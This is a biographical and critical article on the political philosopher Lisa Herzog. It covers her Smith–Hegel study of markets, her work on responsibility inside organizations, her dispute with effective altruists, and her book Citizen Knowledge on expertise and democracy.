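# Lisa Herzog: career, books and public role

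## Training in economics and philosophy, and the Oxford thesis

Lisa Herzog (born 1983) is a German political philosopher who writes about markets, work, large organizations and the place of knowledge in democracy. Much of her work belongs to PPE, the combined study of philosophy, politics and economics. The dates of her career up to 2019 come from Herzog (2019), *CV and list of publications*. She finished an economics degree in Munich in 2007 and a doctorate at Oxford in 2011. She held a postdoctoral post at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland from 2011 to 2013, then worked in Frankfurt until 2016, with a year at Stanford in between. In 2016 she completed her Habilitation, the post-doctoral qualification that German-speaking universities traditionally require for a professorship, at Goethe University Frankfurt. The same year she became professor of political philosophy and theory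 at the Technical University of Munich, and in 2019 she moved to the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. She has been dean of its Faculty of Philosophy since January 2023, according to the university's *L.M. (Lisa) Herzog, Prof*.

### Munich, Oxford and St. Gallen

From 2002 to 2007 Herzog studied economics, philosophy, politics and modern history, mostly at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich and partly at Oxford. She graduated with a Diplom in economics, equivalent to a master's. Her grade of 1.18, on a scale where 1.0 is the best possible, won her a prize for the best economics degree in her year. She then returned to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for foreign students to study there. She earned a Master of Studies in philosophy in 2008 and went on to a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in political theory at New College.

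Herzog wrote the thesis between 2008 and 2011, according to the Global Young Academy, an association of early-career researchers that she later joined. Alan Ryan and Mark Philp supervised it. She defended it on 22 August 2011 and passed without corrections. It won the Political Studies Association's Sir Ernest Barker Prize for the best British dissertation in political theory. Earlier that year she had spent six months as an assistant in business ethics at the Technical University of Munich. At St. Gallen she was a postdoctoral researcher in philosophy, and later also a member of a politics research group on global democratic governance. Oxford University Press published the revised thesis in 2013 as *Inventing the Market: Smith, Hegel, and Political Theory*.

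In the Rhodes Project's *Profile with Lisa Herzog*, a 2013 interview, Herzog said she combined philosophy with economics because she had "a very clear sense early on" that anyone who wants to ask about social justice has to understand economic processes. She added that economics students should look at real economic life as well as learning models, and that common sense is sometimes more useful than theory. But she told Richard Marshall, in *Philosophy of Markets*, that she had been torn between economics and physics as a second subject alongside philosophy. She also tried a few times to leave philosophy, through internships in corporate social responsibility and development cooperation, but came back because she thought that changing economic systems would take better theories.

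### The question behind the thesis

Herzog thought that economists' models took much of what matters about markets for granted. She also thought that political philosophers tended to treat the market as a "black box", arguing about where it should stop and how to correct its results but leaving how it works to economists. She wanted to know what kinds of relations a market creates between people and how it distributes things among them.

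Boscán (2013), an economist writing in *Book Review*, praised her scholarship but found her complaint about abstract mathematical models and their focus on equilibrium unfair, since equilibrium means several things in economics and mathematics is compatible with philosophy. The position she put to Marshall is narrower than the one Boscán attacks. She accepts economists' use of a model for the questions it suits, but worries when they draw wider predictions from it without checking its assumptions and make value judgments without saying so, and Boscán could probably accept most of that.

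To open the black box, Herzog went back to two writers who saw market society when it was young: the Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith (1723–1790) and the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831). Like other recent scholars, she rejects the popular caricatures of Smith as a prophet of the unrestrained market and Hegel as a worshipper of the state. In the abstract of her thesis, *Inventing the Market*, Herzog (2012) treats the two men as the starting points of two traditions, one classical liberal and the other sociological or "communitarian", whose pictures of the market still influence political arguments among people who have read neither. When Marshall asked her for the contrast in brief, she answered, "at the risk of oversimplifying", that Smith sees the market as solving problems, while Hegel sees it as creating them.

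### Two pictures of the market

On Herzog's reading, Smith's view of the market rests on his deism. He thought that a benevolent God had designed the natural order, including the human habit of bargaining and exchanging. Herzog calls his market a "contrivance of nature", in which people who pursue their own gain end up serving others too. This is the idea behind his invisible hand. But natural tendencies can also do harm, so Smith sometimes relies on them and sometimes wants government to channel or correct them. His market needs secure property, impartial laws and a state that provides things markets fail to deliver, such as public education. With these in place, growth leads to what he called "opulence", in which every member of society flourishes. His standard for judging an institution is the "impartial spectator", an imagined onlooker who approves of it only if it has good consequences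 for everyone concerned and does not sacrifice some people's interests to those of others.

In the book, Herzog described wealth in Smith's theory as "trickling down" to the poor. She later told Marshall that the metaphor was misleading, because Smith cared about people being able to "work their way up": finding a job, saving a little money, and gaining enough security for peace of mind.

Hegel wrote about two generations later, when reports of the misery of London's working poor had reached him. He saw the market as a "relic of the state of nature", but valued it as the modern sphere of "subjective freedom", in which people choose their own occupation and pursue their own ends. He also thought that it was unstable, that outcomes in it depended heavily on luck, and that it produced a "rabble", a class of people who cannot lift themselves out of poverty. He therefore held that the market must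 belong to a larger order, *Sittlichkeit* or ethical life, which also includes the family and a constitutional state.

In *Duas maneiras de "domar" o mercado* ("Two ways of 'taming' the market"), Herzog describes the two institutions that do most to tame the market in Hegel's account, one economic and the other sociological. The economic one is the *Polizei*, which for Hegel meant public oversight of people's subsistence and welfare, a much broader role than policing. The sociological one is the corporation, an association of people in the same line of work. Hegel needs the corporation because he does not treat people's preferences as given, to be steered only by changing the rules around them. Herzog leaves open whether all this is enough to contain the market's damage.

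### A typesetter loses his trade

Smith and Hegel both thought that society makes us who we are. Herzog (2011), in *Wer sind wir, wenn wir arbeiten?* ("Who are we when we work?"), points out that this is true even of Smith, whom economists like to invoke when they tell stories about Robinson Crusoe. Smith believed that a human being who grew up alone would have no self-consciousness, because we learn to see ourselves through other people's reactions. His disagreement with Hegel starts with their views of work.

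Schleeter (2017), in a review of *Inventing the Market*, explains what the two pictures imply when a profession disappears. An example is a typesetter who has set newspaper pages in metal type for twenty years when the newspapers switch to computers. In Smith's picture, he owns a set of skills, now called "human capital", and buyers no longer want some of them. He loses income and has to learn something new, which may hurt him badly. But when he took up typesetting he chose an occupation rather than an identity, and the ties that sustain him are with family, friends and neighbours. An open labour market helps him most, because it lets him move freely to another trade.

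In Hegel's picture, he *is* a typesetter. The trade formed his habits and gave him a standing that other people could recognize, which let him value himself. When the trade disappears, he loses some of that, and a new job at the same wage would not automatically restore it. If he finds no new place, he may sink into the class that Hegel feared.

Herzog concludes that people can be embedded in a community in different ways, and that it is too simple to ask whether they are more or less embedded, as philosophers did in the 1980s when Michael Sandel accused John Rawls of imagining an "unencumbered self". She connects this with research by Peter Hall and David Soskice on varieties of capitalism. In "liberal" economies such as the United States, job contracts are on average much shorter, and workers benefit from acquiring general skills. In "coordinated" economies such as Germany, stronger job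 protection makes it worthwhile to invest in specialized skills. A typesetter's life may look more like Smith's picture in one country and more like Hegel's in another. Herzog claims only a resemblance between the ideas and the economies, and leaves aside which shaped the other.

The next question is whether he deserves what has happened to him. Friedrich Hayek, the free-market economist, argued that it makes no sense to ask, since nobody intends the results of an impersonal process. Herzog does not follow him, and finds in Smith a model of how a market could reward desert. Customers and employers choose hardworking, thrifty and honest people over lazy and crooked ones, so over time income follows virtue. For this to work, people have to notice and value these virtues, competition has to be free, and everyone has to be able to walk away from a bad bargain.

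The typesetter was as diligent in his last year as in his first, but his earnings collapsed anyway. A follower of Smith can reply that his diligence will pay again in the next trade, if there is one and he can get into it. Hegel's account makes that doubtful, because a person who leaves a trade loses part of his identity. Schleeter adds that workers who cannot easily leave cannot punish a vicious employer, who may then prosper undeservedly. Herzog calls the assumptions behind the Smithian model "extremely demanding", and holds that the less they apply, the more problematic it becomes to speak of desert in the market at all.

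Philosophers usually associate Smith with "negative" liberty, the absence of interference, and Hegel with "positive" liberty, the capacity to direct one's own life. The typesetter has plenty of negative liberty, since nobody forbids him to apply for any job he likes. Herzog argues that neither thinker would consider this enough. For Smith, exercising negative liberty teaches people self-reliance and so leads to positive liberty on its own, although he also feared that repetitive work makes people "stupid and ignorant" and looked to education to help. Hegel did not expect positive liberty to develop this way. He thought people in the market seek status through possessions and lose control of their lives, and that the corporation helps by offering them recognition among colleagues.

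When Marshall asked which side she was on, Herzog declined to choose. She thinks some markets are as benign as Smith thought, others are as disruptive as Hegel thought, and many lie in between. She wants readers to notice when they are relying on Smith's or Hegel's view of markets.

### Objections from three directions

The most careful criticism of *Inventing the Market* concerns its reading of Hegel, and comes from a largely admiring review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The reviewer thinks Herzog is wrong to attribute to Hegel a view of the economy as both static and "Dionysian". Hegel wrote that wealth accumulates as human needs multiply, so he did believe in growth. He also admired political economy for finding laws beneath a mass of accidents, which fits badly with seeing the market as mere chaos. The reviewer's larger complaint is that Herzog's reading leaves Hegel with nothing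 useful to say about poverty.

The reviewer's objection about growth is mostly mistaken. In the disputed sentence, Herzog denies only that Hegel shared Smith's hope of growth that would "expand the cake for all". The reviewer drops "for all" when rebutting it, and Herzog grants three pages later that Hegel's economy may grow. The reviewer's own account, in which society gets richer while a class emerges that cannot win recognition, supports her narrower claim. The objection about chaos is stronger. An economy can follow laws overall and still be unpredictable for the typesetter inside it, so Herzog's description holds from his position, but "Dionysian" suggests that there is no order to find. Herzog does discuss Hegel's remedies for poverty, but she doubts that they work, and she told Marshall that Hegel never quite resolved the problem.

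Two other reviewers attack her politics from opposite sides. The reviewer in Law & Liberty (*To Make a Market*) finds a "democratic-socialist bias", complains that she barely engages with Hayek, and insists that Hegel saw the rabble as people who had failed to embrace autonomy, not as victims. Thielemann (2021), reviewing the German translation in *Marktapologetik auf politisch-philosophischem Wege*, accuses her of borrowing Smith's authority to defend the market. He quotes her as writing that markets are more just, other things being equal, the closer they come to Smith's model, and takes this as praise for markets as such. But her claim is conditional, and she says plainly that the conditions are hard to meet. Thielemann is more convincing when he observes that she calls for "taming" today's markets yet spends more effort on their emancipatory potential than on reasons for taming them.

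Thielemann also raises a historical objection that is harder to answer. Smith presents market society as a liberation from feudalism that let people better their condition. Thielemann replies that landowners had first enclosed the commons on which ordinary people lived, forcing them to sell their labour to survive. If he is right, the claim that the market set people free looks weaker, and neither Smith's account nor Herzog's use of it addresses the problem.

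Herzog had by then named some limits of her own. In her *Vorwort zur deutschen Übersetzung* (2020), the preface to the German edition, she writes that Smith and Hegel both assume a government able to set the rules for its markets, but markets are now global and regulation is still largely national. She thinks Marx may be a better guide to diagnosing that situation, though she doubts that his remedies could be put into practice or win a democratic majority. She adds that "market economy" is a misleading name, because so much economic activity takes place inside large organizations that run on hierarchy instead of exchange. Neither Smith nor Hegel knew companies of that kind, and she holds such companies responsible for many of the harms that people blame on "the markets". Her next academic monograph, *Reclaiming the System* (2018), is about the people who work in these organizations.

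## Frankfurt and Munich: responsibility in organizations and the dispute over effective altruism

Herzog's interest in organizations grew out of her work on markets. In *Ethics for "cogs in the wheel"* (2015), a guest post on a philosophy blog, she explained that people in markets and much of public life act as members of organizations, not as private individuals.

### Frankfurt, Stanford, Munich and Berlin

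In 2013 Herzog moved from St. Gallen to Frankfurt to join the research project "Moral Agents in Financial Markets". In her list of positions, she places the project at both Goethe University's research cluster "Normative Orders" and the Institute for Social Research, where the Frankfurt School of critical theory began. With Axel Honneth, then the institute's director, she edited *Der Wert des Marktes* (2014, "The Value of the Market"), an anthology of writings on the market from the eighteenth century to the present. She spent the academic year 2014/15 on leave at Stanford as a postdoctoral fellow at the Center for Ethics in Society.

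The thesis for her 2016 Habilitation became *Reclaiming the System*. In Munich she held a tenure-track professorship at the Hochschule für Politik, the Technical University's school of politics. She spent 2017/18 as a fellow of the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study. The Stifterverband's *CV Lisa Herzog* dates the end of the Munich post to 2018, but her own list and the University of Groningen both give 2019.

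For the Frankfurt project, Herzog did fieldwork in a bank with a mission to support development. The bank had started with microcredit, very small loans to poor people, and by 2013 it lent mostly to very small businesses in developing economies. Herzog told the Rhodes Project that such fieldwork was unusual for a philosopher and had made her rethink basic assumptions, for example about how much responsibility a company has for its clients' well-being. She also made two points that reappear in the book. She objected to treating the economy as just a "system", since moral questions arise throughout it, and complained that people who work in one narrow area become unable to understand those in others.

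The University of Groningen's page *Prof. dr. Lisa Herzog* lists several of her other publications from these years, including an edited volume, *Just Financial Markets?* (2017), an article on what could be wrong with a mortgage, and a defence of fieldwork in political theory that she wrote with Bernardo Zacka.

### How decent people do wrong at work

For *Reclaiming the System*, Herzog drew on interviews with 32 people in large organizations and on the work of Max Weber, Émile Durkheim and Hannah Arendt. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she starts from the idea that organizations are a source of moral problems as well as a place where they occur. She rejects the economic view that financial incentives alone control employees. In her view, people can act morally at work, but they need surroundings that support them, which she calls "scaffolding".

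Herzog judges organizations by three norms that she thinks hold across society: respecting every individual, not harming others oneself, and not contributing to harm that many people cause together. The structure of organizations puts all three at risk. Following Weber, she describes an organization as a hierarchy of divided labour held together by rules. Its members take orders, and their actions often affect people they never meet.

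Rules coordinate the work of many people, but applying them strictly can defeat their purpose or cause an injustice. Suppose a large bank requires a collections clerk to start proceedings against every borrower who is ninety days behind, and one borrower is behind only because a death in the family has frozen the household's account. The rule is meant to protect the bank from people who will not pay, but this borrower will. Herzog therefore wants procedures, which she calls "safety vaults", through which an employee can challenge a rule in such a case. The *Notre Dame* reviewer asks who would hear these challenges, and by what criteria. The procedure would be of little use if the clerk had to appeal to a manager whose bonus depends on the sums recovered.

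The clerk also knows very little about the loans in his files. If the sales department misled customers about the interest rate, he is unknowingly helping to enforce contracts he would consider dishonest. Herzog holds that divided knowledge makes people complicit in this way and also deprives work of meaning. The reviewer accepts the first claim but rightly doubts the second. The clerk can take pride in treating callers fairly without knowing where every loan came from, as long as his work does not serve a bad end.

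Sometimes the knowledge exists but does not reach anyone who could act on it. A call-centre worker may have heard the same complaint from forty customers without any manager asking her about it. Herzog calls it an "epistemic injustice" when people low in a hierarchy do not get the respect they deserve as sources of knowledge. She wants organizations to encourage people to share what they know. This requires trust, which she thinks is hard to build in a hierarchy. The reviewer replies that soldiers and surgical teams build it. But members of a surgical team work in the same room and quickly see the results of each other's work, whereas the clerk and the sales department may never meet.

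Culture can make matters worse without anyone intending it. If the clerk's colleagues laugh at anyone who brings up a hard case, newcomers soon learn to keep quiet. Herzog argues that a culture must neither tolerate breaches of the basic norms nor discourage employees from judging their work in moral terms. To guard against a gradual slide, she recommends a strict orientation towards moral rules. Where following such a rule would be unwise, she suggests working "around" it instead of openly breaking it. The reviewer finds this unclear and notes that she does not return to her safety vaults at this point. The vaults are the better of her two suggestions, because a quiet workaround may spare one person but doesn't let anyone else learn that the rule has failed.

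The clerk may also tell himself that he is only doing his job, and that the person who collects debts on Monday has little to do with the one who coaches a football team on Saturday. Herzog opens *How to face the moral challenges of organizations from the inside*, a post for her publisher's blog, by asking whether it is you or a mask that enters your workplace on Monday morning. In the book she looks for a middle way between complete identification with an organization and complete detachment from it. She takes from Arendt the idea of a solitary conscience, from which people can learn what not to do once they have set all roles aside. To find out what they should do, they need to look at the matter from several perspectives, including those of other people and of their own other roles.

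### What employees and organizations owe

Herzog calls the person who acts on such reflection a "transformational agent", someone who uses a position inside an organization to bring it closer to moral standards. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, such a person chooses "voice" over "exit", speaking up instead of leaving. The clerk could collect the cases in which the ninety-day rule misfires, ask colleagues in sales how they sold the loans, and propose an exception for hardship.

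This is a lot to ask of employees who can be dismissed at any time, and much of what Herzog demands of organizations and governments would make it easier. She wants to abolish "employment at will", under which an employer can dismiss people without giving a reason. Dismissals should follow fair procedures, and social insurance should support employees who leave for moral reasons. She also wants employees to have enough time to think about what they are doing, and regulation strong enough to prevent companies from gaining a competitive advantage by violating basic norms.

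Her longer-term proposals go much further. She argues that owning things does not by itself justify authority over people, and that managers may claim such authority only if the corporation promotes the public good. She would build job rotation into all positions and give all employees a chance to assess the morality of what their organization does. She would also introduce workplace democracy, in which employees share in decisions about how their company is run, partly because they would discover moral risks that managers miss.

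The *Notre Dame* reviewer calls the book "a real achievement" but thinks that Herzog moves too quickly from uncontroversial norms to controversial institutions, and that she does not explain why these norms are the basic ones. In the reviewer's view, she says little to defenders of shareholder control or to the public choice theorists who study how interest groups turn regulation to their own benefit, and she hardly mentions trade-offs between moral risk and economic reward. The reviewer adds that democratic discussion has its own power relations, and that some people would rather work in a decent hierarchy under an ordinary contract.

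These objections barely weaken her diagnosis. We can see why misleading borrowers is wrong, and how a clerk can take part in it unknowingly, without a complete theory of respect. Protection against arbitrary dismissal also follows fairly directly, since people who fear for their jobs rarely report problems. The diagnosis supports workplace democracy less directly. A bank with secure jobs, an independent complaints office and outside inspectors might reduce the same risks without giving anyone a vote, and clerks whose pay depends on collections might well vote to keep the ninety-day rule.

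The political scientist Maxwell Cameron (2019) reviewed *Reclaiming the System* in the journal *Perspectives on Politics*, and Herzog replied in her *Response to Maxwell A. Cameron's review*. She also reviewed his *Political Institutions and Practical Wisdom* there. In his *Response to Lisa Herzog's review*, Cameron encouraged political scientists to use her ideas in studying parties, legislatures and the design of constitutions. He worried that the single-minded pursuit of one goal, such as income or rank, puts people who have to balance several at a disadvantage, and he asked whether legislatures could make more room for deliberation across party lines. His extension of her argument is plausible, because a legislator under party discipline faces much the same question as the clerk about the limits of a role.

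### Effective altruism and "economic man"

In October 2015, the year before her Habilitation, Herzog brought the same concern with institutions to a debate about charity. Effective altruism is a movement built on the idea that people should use evidence to do as much good as they can with their money and time. The philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill are among its best-known advocates. Herzog's post *(One of) Effective Altruism's blind spot(s)*, on the group blog Justice Everywhere, won third place in a philosophy prize from the website 3 Quarks Daily. She published a revised version on openDemocracy in February 2016. *Can "Effective Altruism" Really Change The World?* (2016) reprints that version.

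Herzog agreed with effective altruists that people could do much more for those born into worse circumstances, but she disputed their picture of society. In that picture, as she described it, individuals with fixed preferences choose among options to maximize their "utility", the economist's term for how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences. This is the "economic man" of economics textbooks, except that his utility now includes the well-being of other people and animals. She found the picture "consumerist" because donors pick a charity as they would pick the best deal from a menu and then leave the work to someone else. It also leaves out how far institutions and habits shape what people want.

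In the 2016 article she also raised a doubt about measurement, asking how anyone could compare regime change in a dictatorship with less factory farming or better schools in rural India, when philosophers and economists disagree even about the "quality-adjusted life year", a relatively simple measure of health.

Tomer Perry, a commenter on the blog post, thought that Herzog had treated two separate disputes as one. In Perry's view, someone can believe both that institutions shape human behaviour more than anything else and that everyone should do the most good possible, and would then put money and time into changing institutions. Herzog accepted a similar point from another reader, that holding the economist's view does not commit anyone to the moral one, but she still saw deep structural similarities and common historical roots between the two views.

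Herzog replied to Perry that once we recognize how much people depend on shared institutions, a reasonable morality of consequences starts to look like a morality of duties, because institutions survive only if people keep certain duties. She added that she was more interested in practical questions, and in the pictures of society that people rely on without noticing, than in fine theoretical distinctions. She thought these mattered more in argument, and said this preference might make her a "meta-theoretical consequentialist". Her comparison with economic man is therefore a criticism of how some effective altruists imagine society, but it does not refute their principle.

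### Do effective altruists take institutions for granted?

Herzog objected that effective altruists "take the current institutional order as given" and so tacitly deny that anyone can change it. She called this the most dangerous assumption in their worldview. If nobody can change the system, people can only pay to repair some of the damage it does.

In the first comment on the Justice Everywhere post, Tom Parr suggested a more charitable reading. An effective altruist might think that institutions can change but that money does more good elsewhere, or that voting is the better way to change them. Herzog conceded that effective altruism is "in principle compatible" with a focus on systemic change. She explained that by "blind spot" she meant that effective altruists had neglected institutions relative to their importance. Another reader pointed out that effective altruists argue about neglected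 causes among themselves all the time. The openDemocracy article published four months later still contains the original charge almost word for word, without the concession.

Scott Weathers, who worked on global health policy in Washington, replied in openDemocracy's *Can 'effective altruism' change the world?* that Herzog was attacking a straw man. Effective altruists talk first about cheap medical treatments, he wrote, because these are easiest to explain. He credited activism by the Humane League, an animal advocacy group, with helping to get McDonald's, Costco and other companies to adopt cage-free egg policies in 2015. He was himself lobbying for a bill to make the US government's aid agency base its health spending on evidence and impact. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was working on criminal justice, land use and immigration.

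Weathers's weakest example is Wave, an app that charged about 3% for sending money abroad when larger companies charged 10%. Herzog would hardly call a better deal within the existing market a transformation. But the campaigns and the lobbying are attempts to change institutions, so her claim is false of the movement as a whole and remains only as a complaint about its emphasis in 2015.

Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, drew on Herzog's two articles, among others, and turned the objection into a dilemma. If a person's efforts would help bring about a valuable reform, supporting it may well be the most good that person can do, and effective altruism already recommends it. If those efforts would achieve nothing because too few others will join in, it is hard to see why the person should work for reform rather than help someone now. Berkey adds that reform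 is slow, so many of the people it eventually helps will not be those suffering today.

Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, tries to escape the dilemma with a case of two donors. Each can give to GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers cash to very poor people, or to a campaign to lift restrictions on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. Two gifts to the campaign would lift millions out of poverty, but one alone would achieve nothing. If both give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good they individually can, since switching alone to the campaign would cut the total from two people to one. Yet together they miss by far the best outcome. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete and that people should also ask what they can achieve as a group.

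Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, doubts that real donors face this problem. They can talk to each other, and those who want to do the most good have a reason to do so. A single gift also usually changes a real campaign's chances a little, so it is not worthless. Broi thinks that critics should target the working assumptions of effective altruist research rather than the movement's principles. One such assumption is diminishing returns, the idea that each extra dollar for a cause does less good than the one before. Researchers who rely on it could undervalue campaigns that achieve nothing until they have enough supporters.

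Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, quotes Herzog's blog post and responds with a thought experiment in which hundreds of children are drowning in a lake and the community is building a fence around it. A volunteer can help build the fence, which will succeed or fail with or without that help, or serve as a lifeguard and save several children. Freiman thinks the volunteer should spend every available hour as a lifeguard, and that most political activism resembles helping with the fence. He rejects even the moderate view that people should devote at least part of their charitable effort to root causes.

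His conclusion about the lake is right, but he stipulates that the volunteer makes no difference to the fence. Real reformers often have a small chance of achieving something large, and Berkey notes that effective altruists accept such odds when they try to prevent global catastrophes. Freiman also allows that institutional change is sometimes the most good a person can do. The choice of where to give therefore depends on the prospects of the particular reform, and effective altruists already decide this way.

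One reader of Herzog's post mentioned the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that political giving cancels itself out. If some effective altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and others raise $10 million for the Republicans, they have wasted $20 million that could have fed the hungry. Herzog answered that this depends on the evidence, and that she meant what people do in their jobs as well as elections.

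### Change from within

Herzog proposed that people work together to change institutions from the inside, using what they know of their own surroundings, as an alternative to choosing charities "from the armchair". She compared this to repairing a ship plank by plank while sailing on it. She wrote that people should keep donating, but that they remain moral agents in their jobs as well.

The replies do not refute this part of her critique. Freiman defends effective altruism only as an account of beneficence, the duty to help others, and explicitly sets aside other reasons for political action, such as avoiding complicity in injustice. Herzog's norm against contributing to collective harm is one such reason. Suppose the clerk from the bank worked instead for the company that owns the lake, and his job was to leave the gate open. Volunteering as a lifeguard at weekends would not settle whether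 he should leave it open. He may also be one of the few people who know about the gate, which would give him a far better chance of making a difference than one voter among millions.

Herzog told a reader that she had been especially upset by the claim that people should go into investment banking to earn money for effective charities, without first asking whether the work is useful or harmful. She added that some effective altruists had since qualified this claim. Her objection counts against the view that large donations can make up for any harm a person does at work, because she thinks people should not do some things at all. It does not apply to a version of effective altruism that only tells people how to give.

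Herzog had less guidance for donors. When a reader asked which activist groups in poor countries to support, she named Amnesty International and Transparency International, but said she wished she had "a clear-cut answer".

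## Groningen: knowledge, democracy and the economy

Herzog started work in Groningen on 1 October 2019, according to the wiki article *Lisa Herzog*. She later described the move as leaving "German academic feudalism" behind. Her 2023 CV lists her as an associate professor and Rosalind Franklin Fellow from 2019. The university uses this fellowship to recruit women on their way to full professorships. The foundation behind the Ammodo Science Award, however, calls her a professor from the same year.

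From 2021 to 2025 she also directed the university's Centre for Philosophy, Politics and Economics, which holds workshops and conferences for researchers who combine the three fields. In 2022 it hosted one of these events with the Wharton School in Philadelphia. Herzog organized it with Julian Jonker and Brian Berkey, her critic in the dispute over effective altruism. She became dean in January 2023. In the University of Groningen's *Lisa Herzog appointed as new dean of the Faculty of Philosophy* (2022), she said she wanted to build on the faculty's contacts with the wider university and beyond. She was still dean on 27 November 2026, when the university last updated her staff page.

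Herzog received her main Dutch honours in these years. On 14 September 2021 she won the Ammodo Science Award for fundamental research, a prize for mid-career researchers. She was one of eight winners and received €300,000 for a research project, according to the University of Groningen's *Lisa Herzog receives Ammodo Science Award 2021* (2021). The foundation praised her for combining political philosophy with economics and the social sciences, and for showing that employees work for companionship and meaning as well as money. She spent the grant on a project about the political philosophy of work. In 2023 she won a Vici grant, which the Dutch research council gives to senior researchers to build up a research group. Her project, "Working Democracy", runs until 2030 and examines how democracies should understand and organize work. It covers digital, precarious and migrant work and the relation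 between paid and unpaid work, according to the University of Groningen.

In May 2025 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) elected Herzog as one of 17 new members, who are appointed for life. According to *KNAW appoints Lisa Herzog and Elise van Nederveen Meerkerk as new members*, published by SCOOP, a research programme in which she is a fellow, the grounds were excellent research and a contribution to society. The University of Groningen's *KNAW appoints three professors of UG/UMCG as new members* (2025) also mentions her mentoring of refugee scholars and her efforts as dean to promote a democratic style of administration. She had belonged to De Jonge Akademie, the academy's counterpart for younger researchers, since March 2022, and joined the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities in 2023.

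### Markets, experts and public debate

Herzog's first Groningen monograph, *Citizen Knowledge* (Herzog 2024), belongs to political epistemology, the study of how knowledge and politics affect each other. Scholars in this field often argue about whether voters know enough for democracy to work. On The Loop, a political science blog, Herzog suggested that it is better to ask what democracies need to handle knowledge well, and the book gives her answer. The University of Groningen's *New book release Lisa Herzog* reported that Oxford University Press released it on 24 August 2023, free to read online. The copyright date is 2024.

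The book is largely a reply to Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 he argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among so many people that no planning office could collect it, and that prices make collecting it unnecessary. When frost destroys part of the coffee harvest, coffee gets more expensive and people drink less of it, even if they haven't heard about the frost. Herzog told the University of Groningen in 2023 that when she began studying economics, many people thought the free market was the best solution to every problem of knowledge. She accepts that much knowledge is scattered, but denies that markets are the only way to deal with it or that all knowledge is equally hard to collect.

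She distinguishes three ways in which societies create and pass on knowledge: markets, communities of experts, and democratic deliberation, in which citizens exchange reasons before they decide. One of her examples, smoking, shows why a society needs all three. A cigarette maker can learn from sales how many people will buy at a given price, but not that smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers found that out by gathering evidence, which was starting to accumulate by the 1940s, and criticizing each other's work. But their studies could not settle whether a government should tax cigarettes, restrict their sale or leave smokers alone. Citizens have to argue about that, because the answer depends on how much they value health and freedom.

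Sellers often know more than buyers, advertising misleads people, and financial markets are often wrong about the future. Herzog thinks markets therefore need regulation even to work as Hayek described. Companies also have a reason to seek knowledge that raises profits and to hide knowledge that would make them responsible for harm. Following the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, she recounts how the tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades by paying the few scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, courting Nobel Prize winners from unrelated fields and sending thousands of booklets to doctors.

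The campaign worked because it exploited a strength of science. Researchers are supposed to doubt each other's results, so someone who wants to mislead the public can present an ordinary disagreement as proof that nobody knows anything. In *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* (2020), an essay on the philosopher Cristina Lafont, Herzog argues that deferring to experts on technical matters is not blind, since experts know more about them. The difficulty for lay people is telling who really is an expert and deciding what to do when experts disagree.

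The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose the ends and leave the means to experts. Lafont rightly objects that citizens also need to justify to each other the laws that serve as means. A tobacco tax and a ban on smoking in bars may both reduce cancer, but the tax falls hardest on poor smokers and the ban affects bar owners, so choosing between them is a political decision as well as a medical one. Herzog's own model is a "partnership" built on trust, in which expert communities supply knowledge and look after the points where it enters politics.

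Deliberation fails when citizens cannot agree on basic facts, or when they treat politics like a football match and never seriously consider the other side. Herzog rejects the idea of a "marketplace of ideas" in which truth wins as long as speech is unregulated. She also suspects that advertising has weakened respect for truth more than postmodern philosophy has, because it gets people used to public speech that nobody expects to be truthful. She offers this only as a hypothesis for future historians.

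### What a democracy has to build

Herzog calls the remedy "epistemic infrastructure", meaning the institutions and practices through which a society creates, checks and corrects knowledge and passes it on to the people who make decisions. It includes schools, news media, civil society organizations and trade unions, and she also proposes ways to improve the internet. In the tobacco case, a good infrastructure would have included research not funded by the industry, and journalists who did not give a paid doubter the same weight as a whole field of medicine.

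NJB's *Citizen knowledge and democratic institutionalism*, an announcement in a Dutch law journal, describes Herzog's position as the "epistemic primacy of politics", meaning that democratic politics should set the rules that keep knowledge reliable and accessible. A government could use such rules to protect itself from criticism. Part of Herzog's answer, as the philosopher Pierre-Yves Néron (2024) explains in his review *Citizen Knowledge*, is that some political effort should go into protecting institutions that produce knowledge without political control. An independent statistics office is an example, since parliament creates it by law but does not choose its figures. The arrangement still depends on politicians respecting that independence, which Herzog cannot guarantee.

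Herzog does not try to persuade people who reject democracy itself. Some critics respond to voters' ignorance by calling for more power for experts, others for more markets. Herzog treats democracy as "nonnegotiable" and asks how to make it work better. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this attitude "democratic fundamentalism". She accepts the charge when it comes to basic values, but remains an experimentalist about institutions. This is a reasonable way to limit a book, but it means that evidence of voters' ignorance can change her mind only about how to organize democracy, not about how much of it to have. That matters for her next book, which calls for much more democracy.

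Néron admires *Citizen Knowledge* but thinks Herzog avoids the subject of neoliberalism. She says the word has become a polemical term with little analytic use. Néron replies that it refers to a well-financed, well-organized movement that spent decades promoting markets and attacking rival institutions. He wonders whether she is too optimistic about undoing the movement's work. He answers on her behalf that even a harsh diagnosis needs a hopeful theory of what good institutions would look like.

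That answer defends having an ideal but does not address his point about power. Herzog notes a "strange discrepancy" between academic economists, who have long known the limits of markets, and public debate, which carried on as if markets had none. If good arguments already existed and had little effect, better ones may not help much either. Her tobacco example suggests the same, since the industry delayed regulation without winning the scientific argument. She needs an account of how citizens can defeat organized interests, whatever she calls them. The debate continued in the journal Œconomia in December 2024, with Samuel Ferey's comment *Consumers, Citizens and Experts* and Herzog's *Response to Comments*.

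### Why an unequal economy makes unequal citizens

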